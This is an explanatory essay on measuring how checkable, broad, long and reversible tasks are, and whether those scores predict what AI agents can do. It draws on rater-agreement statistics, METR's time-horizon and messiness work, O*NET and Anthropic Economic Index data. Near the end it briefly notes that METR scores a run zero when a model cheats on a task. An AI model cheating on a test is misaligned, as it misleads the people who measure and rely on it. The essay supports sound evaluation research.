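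A proof can raise the patch's checkability from 4 to 5. The developer proves that no input can make the program read memory it shouldn't, rather than showing that one attack fails. The proof covers only that property, and it might take 50 hours instead of five, which raises the length score from 2 to 3. A test suite can also raise a programming task's checkability from 3 to 4 if the person who writes the tests knows what the users need.

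Each of these changes takes effort and leaves a further question that is harder to check, such as whether the copy resembles the real network or whether the specification is complete. As with writing a test suite, the effort is easiest to justify when it serves many tasks, such as every patch and exercise that uses the same copy of a network.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people using the rubric separately would probably agree about the patch and the proof. They could easily differ by four points on the safety case's reversibility if only one of them included the release. Writing down the four parts of the task would remove that disagreement, but they might still disagree about whether machine learning and statistics count as one field or two.

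The share of tasks on which two scorers agree is easy to calculate and often misleading, because they would agree sometimes even if they scored at random. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the scorers always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

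Suppose two people label 100 tasks as "checkable" or "not checkable". Each says "checkable" 70 times, and they agree on 80 tasks. By chance, both would say "checkable" on 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the tasks, and both would say "not checkable" on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. So $p_e$ is 0.58, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is roughly ±0.19. With only six tasks it would be about ±0.76, so we would learn almost nothing about the rubric by comparing two people's scores for the table above.

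Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If each scorer labelled 90 of 100 tasks "checkable" and they still agreed on 80, they would not have agreed on any "not checkable" task. Chance agreement would be 82%, and kappa would be −0.11. This matters for safety work, where the rare label (a task that nobody can check, or an action that nobody can undo) is often the important one.

In the forum post *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, the author and five automatic labellers judged whether each of 100 texts turned an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. The author found this in nine texts, and the automatic labellers found it in 0, 1, 40, 72 and 78. Kappa was close to zero. Yet across all six rules, one model agreed with the author 84.5% of the time, largely because most rules had one label that was nearly always right. Because only one person labelled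 the texts, the results can't show whether the models judged poorly or the definition was too vague.

On a scale from 0 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 0 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more, usually in proportion to their square, so it would suit the rubric better.

### Eighteen scales for what a question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether language models can score tasks with a rubric. The team, which is different from the Zhou, Xu and colleagues who studied verifiers, wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands of whoever answers it.

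| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
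| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is); volume (how long it takes) |

Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, and each level has a description and three example questions. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so about one in 100 can at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers want these to be ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They haven't yet calibrated the levels against how many people can answer the questions, so for now it is safer to treat the scores as ranks. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer, for example 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

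GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which makes 289,944 scores. People typically needed 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 questions on one scale, so scoring everything by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

To test the scores, five of the paper's authors scored 50 questions per scale, with three people for each question. They then met to discuss every question on which their scores differed by two or more points, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. The researchers measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$:

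$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of a question's scores, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance expected if scorers picked levels at random, about 2.9 for six levels. Scores of 3, 3 and 4 give an agreement of 0.89, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66. By convention, agreement above 0.7 counts as good. Before their discussion, the humans averaged 0.83, with a range of 0.70 to 0.91 across the 18 scales. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human scores averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. A much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 0.74.

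These figures are not comparable with kappa. Suppose the correct score is 0 for nine questions in ten and 1 for the tenth. A scorer who gives every question a 0 gets an average $r_{WG}$ of 0.98 and a kappa of 0. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by including at least three questions from every level, but reporting weighted kappa as well would have been more informative. The human scorers also wrote the paper, and outsiders might agree less. Even they misread some terms, lacked the knowledge to judge some of the hardest questions, and sometimes couldn't explain their own scores afterwards, perhaps because they were tired.

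The scores predict success. The researchers ran 15 models, from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, on all the questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical method to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured the predictions by the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

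| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 scores | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On entire benchmarks left out of training, the 19 scores still reached 0.75, while the other two methods lost much more accuracy. On familiar tasks, the predicted probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average, compared with three or four for the alternatives. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues add that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set. Other researchers have reused the method in *Scales++* (2025), which applies 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for whole benchmarks.

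The scales can also explain results that look contradictory. One small reasoning model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another, although both are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. Typical questions on the first require level 2 or less in the three kinds of reasoning that matter most, while those on the second require about level 4 or 5. The model's ability on these scales, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time, was between 4.2 and 4.5. Like a time horizon, this measure of ability puts the task and the system on the same scale.

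Two of the rubric's four properties have counterparts here. The preprint defines volume by the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, which nearly matches the length scale. Counting how many of the five knowledge scales exceed some level would give a crude breadth score. No scale covers checkability or reversibility, though reversibility hardly matters for exam questions. The researchers removed questions that were hard to check. They rejected benchmarks whose questions had several valid answers or required long answers, then dropped questions that GPT-4o rated as badly ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked. They discarded about 12% of the remainder because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Their results are good evidence that people and models can agree on how much knowledge or reasoning a question demands, but they don't show whether the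 same scorers would agree on how checkable a safety case is.

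## Do the three properties vary independently?

In the six safety tasks scored above, breadth and checkability have a correlation of −0.88, so the broader tasks tend to be harder to check. Length, the rubric's substitute for required autonomy, has a correlation of −0.15 with checkability and 0.41 with breadth. These figures are nearly useless as evidence about safety work in general because the six tasks are only illustrations. Even if they had been drawn at random, the true correlation between breadth and checkability could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.99.

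Whether the properties go together matters to anyone who hopes to rely on Tool AI. Suppose half of all tasks are easy to check, half are narrow and half require little autonomy. If the properties are independent, one task in eight has all three. Now score each property so that a higher number suits a limited system better, and suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of tasks with all three properties is

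$$P = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{3\arcsin\rho}{4\pi}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the share of tasks with all three properties doubles from an eighth to a quarter, as does the share with none. The share of mixed tasks falls from three quarters to a half. Limited systems could then do more tasks without anyone changing them, but people could bring fewer tasks within reach by fixing a weak property, for instance by writing tests.

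### Why they might go together

Long tasks usually leave more to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. This is one unusual company, and the reading time measures the volume of output, not how hard it is to judge. But volume may understate the problem, because parts that are right on their own can conflict with each other. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if a checker has to consider every pair, the work grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

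A broad task needs several kinds of checker. Suppose experts in five fields review an answer, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good work. If they err independently, only 77% of good answers get past all five. The extra reviewers also do little to catch any particular error, since a lawyer won't notice a mistake in the chemistry. Errors that depend on more than one field may escape every reviewer. A chemist may know that a compound is stable at room temperature, and an engineer may know how hot the pipe gets, without either noticing that the compound will break down in the pipe.

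Late feedback can force a system to work for longer without correction. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a week of work followed by a three-week laboratory test. The project takes 40 weeks if the team waits for each result before starting the next step. A team that can't wait that long has to start later steps before the first result arrives, so a mistake in the first step can spoil four weeks of work. This effect depends on the deadline. If the team had enough time to wait for each result, the slow tests would not require more autonomy.

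An irreversible step can't be checked by trying it and undoing it if it goes wrong. A company can show a new web page to 1% of its visitors and withdraw it if sales fall, but a government can't sign a treaty for a week as a test. The checker has to predict the result instead, which usually takes more expertise and produces more errors. Irreversible steps are easier to check when they can be tried on a realistic copy first, which is why pilots practise engine failures in simulators.

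### Links that come from the definitions

Some correlations would appear even if these mechanisms didn't exist, because the scores share an ingredient. Check latency lowers checkability, and on a measure like Jaques's time-span of discretion it also raises autonomy. Suppose the checkability score $C$ falls with the cost of a check $K$ and its latency $L$, while the autonomy score $A$ rises with latency and with the pace of the work $P$:

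$$C = -(K + L), \qquad A = P + L$$

If $K$, $L$ and $P$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between $C$ and $A$ is −0.5. Defining required autonomy by the number of actions between human inputs avoids this correlation, because a person can give an input without knowing the final verdict.

The rubric in the previous section has the opposite problem. Its middle levels of checkability compare the work of checking with the work of doing the task. If checking takes $V$ hours and the task takes $T$, this part of the score depends on $T/V$, and

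$$\log\frac{T}{V} = \log T - \log V$$

When $T$ and $V$ are unrelated and their logarithms have equal variance, length correlates at +0.71 with this version of checkability. Long tasks look easier to check only because length is part of the score. A study that measured checkability by hours of checking alone could find a negative correlation in the same tasks. It is safest to report the cost, latency and error rates of checking separately.

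Correlations also depend on how work is divided into tasks. Joining two tasks adds their lengths, combines their fields and often leaves the whole only as checkable as its least checkable part. A data set that mixes month-long projects with ten-minute errands will therefore tend to show that longer tasks are broader and harder to check, even if the projects are made up of average errands.

Measuring a task's length by the operations an agent performed, instead of those the task required, adds another false correlation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the required horizon from the realized horizon, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into 80. Agents probably fail more often when they can't check their own progress, so hard-to-check tasks will look longer than they are.

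### Tasks that break the pattern

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Even two dozen agents working for that long would add up to 264 agent-days. Yet a proof checker can verify every step, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement, which is a few lines long, is the theorem they meant. A proof ten times as long would need more computing to check but hardly any more human effort.

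Other features of the project made it easier. The agents could follow the human proof that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, and their goal fit on one line, which is true of very few long tasks. One researcher could hardly have approved every step, so the agents were granted a lot of autonomy, but the project may have required much less. A patient team could have assigned one intermediate result at a time and run the checker on each. The project's breadth depends on which list of fields is used. The proof draws on several branches of mathematics, but O*NET would count them all as one area.

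A single medical judgement can be short, broad and hard to check. A doctor may take ten minutes to decide whether a frail patient should have heart surgery. The decision draws on cardiology, anaesthetics, the patient's other illnesses, the law on consent and what the patient wants from life. If the patient dies during the operation, the decision may still have been right, since nobody can know what would have happened without surgery. The records of a thousand similar patients could show whether the doctor decides well on average, but not whether this decision was right. A minister deciding whether to close schools during an epidemic has the same problem and far fewer similar cases to learn from.

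A task can also be long without having many consequential steps. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark the paper also mentions, runs exceed 20 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), although the decisions are simple.

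In fact, it is possible to find a task for every combination of the three properties.

| Checking | Breadth | Required autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | Low | Fix a bug that an automatic test covers |
| Easy | Narrow | High | Fly a drone around a race course |
| Easy | Broad | Low | Answer a general-knowledge quiz |
| Easy | Broad | High | Keep an island's power and water running while its radio link is down |
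| Hard | Narrow | Low | Judge whether a philosophical argument is sound |
| Hard | Narrow | High | Improvise a jazz duet |
| Hard | Broad | Low | Advise on surgery for a frail patient |
| Hard | Broad | High | Lead the response to an attack on a hospital's network |

So the properties are separate in principle, but finding out how often each combination occurs in real work requires data.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

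METR made the best-known attempt to score tasks on properties like these. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper that introduced time horizons, the researchers rated METR's tasks of a minute or more on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to make real work harder for AI than a typical benchmark. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent, and a task's messiness score is the number present. The factors can be grouped by the properties discussed here.

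| Property | METR's factors |
|---|---|
| Checkability | Scoring is not fully automatic; the agent has no easy way to check its answer during the run; scoring criteria are partly hidden; the answer must serve a purpose that the instructions only imply; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| Reversibility | The starting state is hard to restore; an early mistake could permanently lower the score; a limited resource can't be replenished |
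| Required autonomy | The environment changes by itself; the task needs real-time coordination; opponents exploit weak play |
| Breadth | None |
| Other | The task comes from real life; the situation is novel; the agent must seek information, modify its own tools or improve itself |

Messier tasks tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. AI agents also did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain. The researchers warn that these figures probably exaggerate the effect, because they chose the messiness factors partly on the basis of what seemed to give models trouble at the time.

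The link between length and messiness is evidence that the properties go together, but it is hard to tell which ones. A task with hidden scoring criteria, no way to check an answer and an implied purpose gets the same messiness score of 3 as a task with a limited resource, a changing environment and opponents. The total therefore doesn't show whether the checkability factors occur together with the reversibility factors, or whether either group is responsible for the link with length. The link could even come mostly from the real-life factor, if METR's longer tasks are more often real projects. Publishing a correlation for each pair of factors would help show which properties go together.

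The tasks also cover only the tidy end of the scale. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In the first version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues write that a program scores every task, that most environments don't change unless the agent acts, and that very few tasks penalize a single mistake. Properties that hardly vary within a set of tasks can't show much correlation there, even if they are strongly correlated in other tasks.

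A small experiment by METR gives reason to be cautious about treating mess as a single quantity. METR took a task in which the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and gave less guidance on where to look. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1, now an old model, also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report". o1 often searched for those exact words, which the document didn't contain, and then guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely.

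### Knowledge and freedom across occupations

O*NET's ratings cover much more of the economy. *Descriptive dimensions of US occupations with data from the ONET* reports a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions to explain why many ratings rise and fall together. It found four: substantive complexity, work with people versus things, physical demands, and bureaucracy (work in hierarchical organizations). Substantive complexity, an older idea in the sociology of work, covers freedom to make decisions, active learning, and the chance to use and extend one's abilities. Finding these together in one dimension suggests that occupations that demand more learning also tend to leave more decisions to the worker.

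This is only weak evidence that breadth and required autonomy go together. Substantive complexity reflects how demanding the knowledge is more than how many fields it covers, so a mathematician can score high with one field. O*NET asks how much freedom workers have "to make decisions without supervision", which measures the autonomy they are granted rather than the autonomy their work requires. An employer may give experts more freedom because it trusts them or because nobody else understands their work. Some researchers also build the link into their measure. *Comparing self-reported and O*NET-based assessments of job control* averages two ratings of freedom with one of how much new knowledge the work requires. A correlation between that scale and a count of knowledge areas would arise partly because both include knowledge.

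O*NET also rates the consequences of error by asking how serious the result would usually be if the worker made a mistake that was not readily correctable. Because the question covers only mistakes that are hard to correct, the rating measures the size of the harm, not how often mistakes can be undone. None of the four dimensions is specifically about error. O*NET also doesn't appear to rate how easily someone else could check the work, so its data can't be used to settle how checkability relates to breadth and autonomy.

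Occupations are also a poor guide to tasks. O*NET rates occupations, which the National Academies describe as broader than jobs, so an occupation may rate high on both knowledge and freedom even if the tasks that need the most knowledge allow the least freedom. For example, a biochemist might choose research topics freely but follow a strict protocol when handling a dangerous virus. Handel praises O*NET's scope and sampling but criticises its vague items and duplicated content. Duplication is a particular problem for factor analysis, because several near-copies of one question can look like an important dimension.

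Autonomy may not be one property. *Emerging Forms of Precariousness Related to Autonomy at Work* split it into nine aspects and calculated the correlation between each pair. The highest correlation reported was 0.43, between workers' control over their methods and control over their pace, while most pairs were between −0.2 and 0.2. Control over methods had almost no relation to the type of contract (0.03). Studies that use different aspects to represent autonomy could easily get different answers.

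### Correlations in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring tasks. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used Claude to estimate several attributes of about a million anonymized chats from November 2025, including how long the task would take a person alone, how much decision-making the user left to Claude (from 1 to 5) and how many years of education a reader would need to understand the request.

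Longer tasks did not always get more autonomy in these data. Requests for software development would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average, and requests for help with everyday life 1.8 hours, but both averaged about 3.5 for autonomy. Chat users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on requests that needed more education to understand. Businesses that used Claude through their own software gave it less autonomy, whatever the level of education. Anthropic (2026) found that users granted more autonomy in February 2026 than they had in November, although the average task had become about two minutes shorter and the average request needed slightly less education. These changes are tiny, and Anthropic thinks the decline in complexity reflects a shift towards casual use.

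Anthropic (2026) found a stronger correlation in June, when it sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Across about 30 types of output, average autonomy and the typical number of tokens had a correlation of 0.68. Users left the most to Claude when it built apps, websites, games or presentations, and the least when it translated text, did calculations or answered questions. But tokens measure how much text the model processes, not how long a person would take to do the task. The correlation also compares averages, so it could be much weaker among individual conversations, where a user may describe a one-page website in great detail or request a very long translation in a few words.

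Much of the autonomy in these data also depends on which product people used. For 26 of 31 types of output, users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in its chat and office apps. About two thirds of the overall difference came from users delegating more within the same kinds of work. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the apps and one instruction in Claude Code.

Appel and colleagues also show that averaging can reverse a relationship. Claude rated its own success lower in countries where requests needed more education, but higher in US states where they did, though the state-level relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for other attributes. Correlations across occupations or types of output could reverse in the same way.

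None of these reports measured breadth or checkability. Years of education measure how advanced a request is, not how many fields it draws on, and Claude's estimate of its own success doesn't show how easily anyone else could check the result. Using one model to estimate every attribute could also raise the correlations between them, because a general impression of difficulty may influence every estimate.

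### The tasks that are missing

Every source so far leaves out some kinds of work, which can create or hide a correlation between the properties. Long fuzzy tasks are even harder to include in a benchmark than short fuzzy ones because, as Kwa and colleagues note, realistic long tasks often have success criteria so complex that someone has to grade them by hand.

In a hypothetical world with 100 tasks of each kind in this table, length and fuzziness are unrelated. A benchmark drawn from that world keeps most of the short, checkable tasks and very few of the long, fuzzy ones.

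| Kind of task | In the world | Share kept | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, checkable | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Short, fuzzy | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Long, checkable | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Long, fuzzy | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The benchmark has 140 short tasks and 55 long ones, and also 140 checkable tasks and 55 fuzzy ones. The correlation between length and fuzziness is therefore

$$\frac{90 \times 5 - 50 \times 50}{\sqrt{140 \times 55 \times 140 \times 55}} = \frac{-2050}{7700} \approx -0.27$$

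In the benchmark, 36% of the short tasks are fuzzy but only 9% of the long ones are, so someone who studied only these tasks would conclude that long tasks tend to be easier to check. The same selection can also hide a real correlation. If the world had 130 tasks in each of the first and last rows and 70 in each of the others, the true correlation would be +0.30, but the correlation in the benchmark would be about −0.07.

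Leaving out long tasks and fuzzy tasks wouldn't create a correlation by itself. If the benchmark kept 28% of the tasks that are both long and fuzzy, the correlation would stay at zero, because 28% is the result of multiplying the two separate reductions together (50% × 50% / 90%). The correlation arises because the benchmark keeps less than 28% of them.

If researchers knew what share of each kind of task the benchmark kept, they could correct the distortion by counting each long, fuzzy task 20 times. But with only five such tasks, the result would depend heavily on luck. If the benchmark happened to include eight, the estimated number in the whole world would rise from 100 to 160, and if it included none, weighting could not correct for their absence.

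Leaving long, messy tasks out of a benchmark should make length and messiness look less related than they are, yet METR still found that longer tasks were messier. The link could well be stronger in real work. But the 16 factors mix so many properties that we can infer little from this about checkability in particular.

Records of everyday use also miss some tasks, because people choose which ones to bring. In data from businesses' software, Claude's estimated success rate fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. In chats, it fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way, but warn that users may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail. If people delegate long tasks mainly when they can check the result, the long tasks in these records will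 be unusually checkable, as they are in a benchmark.

### A study that could settle it

No published study appears to have measured checkability, breadth and required autonomy on the same representative set of tasks. METR's factors leave out breadth, while O*NET and the Economic Index leave out checkability. The 18 demand scales cover knowledge and length, but they were tested on questions with clear answers.

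A better study would sample tasks from people's work rather than from benchmarks. Researchers could message a random sample of workers at random moments and ask what task they were doing. This would oversample long tasks, since a 40-hour task is 40 times as likely to be under way at a given moment as a one-hour task. Weighting each task by one divided by its length would correct that. The researchers would also need a fixed rule for where a task ends, such as when somebody else could use the result.

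Around 400 equally weighted tasks would give each correlation a margin of error of about ±0.1. The study would need more tasks if they were weighted unequally, or if it reported separate results for software, medicine and alignment research. Different people should rate each property, so that a rater's general impression of a task's difficulty doesn't affect all three ratings. With two raters per property and 15 minutes per rating, 400 tasks would take 600 hours, which a research group could manage.

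Ratings are noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the two sets of ratings have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ (the share of their variation that reflects real differences between tasks), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the ratings of two properties have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of −0.5 between the properties would appear as about −0.32. Having two raters per property would let the researchers estimate the reliabilities and correct for them. They should also test the ratings against direct measurements on a small random subset of tasks. For checkability, they could give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong answers and record the time, cost and errors. For required autonomy, they could repeat the 960-run experiment described earlier, but even ten tasks would take 9,600 runs.

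The analysis should report a rank correlation for each pair of properties, which uses only the order of the scores, along with the number of tasks in each of the eight combinations. It should also compare tasks of similar length. Suppose checkability and breadth have a correlation of −0.4, checkability and length −0.6, and breadth and length +0.6. The correlation between checkability and breadth with length held constant is then

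$$\frac{-0.4 - (-0.6)(0.6)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.6^2)(1 - 0.6^2)}} \approx -0.06$$

In that case, broad tasks would be harder to check mostly because they are longer. Dividing them into shorter pieces might help, as long as someone can check how the pieces fit together. If the correlation stayed near −0.4, shorter pieces would not be much easier to check unless each also drew on fewer fields.

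## Do the scores predict which tasks AI can do?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. If he is right, predictions of which tasks AI can do should be more accurate when they consider a task's checkability as well as its length, and people could tell in advance which jobs AI will be able to do first.

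Easy checks could help AI do a task in two ways. An agent that can run tests while it works can find and fix its mistakes. Developers can also train models on checkable tasks, which is the mechanism behind Wei's "verifier's law", and the skills a model gains this way may help even on tasks where it can't see the tests. The effect of running tests should appear when researchers compare tasks within one benchmark, while the effect of training should appear mainly when they compare whole kinds of work.

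### Twenty-five factors

In 2026 a researcher tested the hypothesis on the tasks METR uses to measure its time horizons. The researcher gave GPT-5.4 access to each task's environment and the tools an agent would have, then asked it to explore the files and mark about 25 factors as present or absent. Many of these factors correspond to properties discussed above.

| Property | Examples of factors |
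|---|---|
| Checkability | The agent can see its exact score as often as it likes; it can calculate a good approximation of the score; it gets error messages or test results as it works |
| Reversibility | The agent can't reach a state that is hard to recover from |
| Length and structure | The task splits into much shorter parts; experts could work on it in parallel or take over from each other |
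| Novelty | The agent needs only approaches it already knows; the task resembles common training tasks |
| Breadth | None, though one factor asks whether the task is purely software engineering |

The outcome was how far each task departed from the success rate that its length predicts. For a model $m$ and a task that takes a human time $t$, the departure is

$$r_m = \sigma\big(\beta_m(\log h_m - \log t)\big) - s_m$$

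where $s_m$ is the model's actual success rate on the task and the first term is the prediction from METR's curve for that model. If the curve predicts 60% and the model succeeds in two runs out of six, the departure is 0.27, so the task is harder for the model than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the departures over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). Without this subtraction, any factor that is common in long tasks would appear to make tasks harder.

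Before the main analysis, the researcher named the three factors they considered most promising. One was close to Greenblatt's hypothesis: the agent can calculate a good approximation of its score with little effort, and the task needs no new ideas. Another was that the agent can improve its solution step by step with known approaches, or that the task is so routine that it needs no such improvement. The effects of all three were small and very uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction to what was expected. Only one of the other factors, whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures.

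The researcher still believes that agents are unusually good at some kinds of task, but takes the result as moderate evidence that simple, measurable properties don't describe those tasks well.

### Why a real effect could stay hidden

A program scores all of METR's tasks, so the test couldn't compare them with tasks that need an expert's judgement to score. The checkability factors measure only how much the agent can find out about its score while it works.

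As with METR's messiness factors, a narrow range can hide a real correlation. Suppose checkability and success have a correlation of $r$ across all work, and let $u$ be the spread of checkability within the set divided by its spread across all work. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it, the correlation within the set is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

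With $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.2$, the correlation within the set is only 0.11. An analysis of, say, 150 tasks that corrects for testing 25 factors would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value were at least about 0.3. Without the correction, the true value would still have to be at least about 0.2.

The human times are another source of error. Suppose a task really takes an hour but METR's records say three, and a model has a one-hour horizon. With a steepness of 1, METR's curve then predicts 25% success instead of 50%, so the timing error makes the task look 25 percentage points easier than expected. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting for such noise might reduce the best models' horizons by between 0% and 60%. A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found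 that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, while a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. So the trend in horizons may be reliable enough for forecasting, even though individual task times are too noisy to reveal small effects of other attributes.

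GPT-5.4's marks may also have been wrong. The researcher found them reasonable in a limited number of spot checks, but sometimes didn't understand a task well enough to judge. METR gives a run a score of 0 if the model cheats, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Some tasks also rely on websites that have changed since people were timed on them.

After reading many of the models' transcripts, the researcher guessed that agents do best when a task resembles their training and when they can improve a solution in small steps. Both patterns would be consistent with agents being weak at finding new approaches. Agents also do better on the MirrorCode benchmark than on METR's own tasks. METR similarly guesses that this is because MirrorCode has precise, checkable specifications, because agents were trained on similar tasks, or both. These explanations are hard to separate because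 developers prefer to train on tasks they can check.

### Predicting success from the task's files

A larger study had more success with task features. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used published results from four programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GSO (making programs run faster) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working through a computer's command line). They gave each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $d$, so that the chance of success is

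$$p = \sigma(\theta - d)$$

The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from records of which agents had solved which tasks. A language model then graded every task on 15 features, including how easy the work is to check and how much specialised knowledge it needs. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these grades and tested it on tasks not used to fit it. The table gives the chance that a successful attempt had received a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

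| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| The 15 features | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Difficulty estimated from all the results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The features closed about half of the gap between the top and bottom rows on SWE-bench Verified and about a third of it on the others. They also predicted results on benchmarks not used to fit the formula, though less accurately. When Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, it scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

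This doesn't contradict the null result on METR's tasks, because Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty itself, while the METR analysis first removed whatever human time could explain. A grader that could only guess how long each task would take might do quite well on the benchmarks. In BRIDGE, another 2026 study, Liu and colleagues found that difficulty estimated in this way rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found much the same except for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. The features therefore probably predict difficulty partly because they track how long tasks take. The accuracy figures are also for all 15 features together, so they don't show how much ease of verification adds.

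The language model that graded the features could read the correct solution and the tests as well as the instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that saw only the instructions scored 0.786, and one that saw everything scored 0.845. On GSO the scores were 0.710 and 0.774, and most of the difference came from seeing the solution. Unlike a benchmark designer, someone forecasting whether AI will soon solve an open research problem has no solution to give the model.

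### Work without an answer key

To learn whether checkability matters, researchers need results on tasks that no program can score as well as on tasks that one can. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on both in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their November 2026 update for METR. On tasks with checkable answers, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

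Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, because a model with that horizon would complete about 40% of 40-hour tasks if success falls with length as it did for METR's earlier models. But most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the horizon is less certain than the exact figure suggests.

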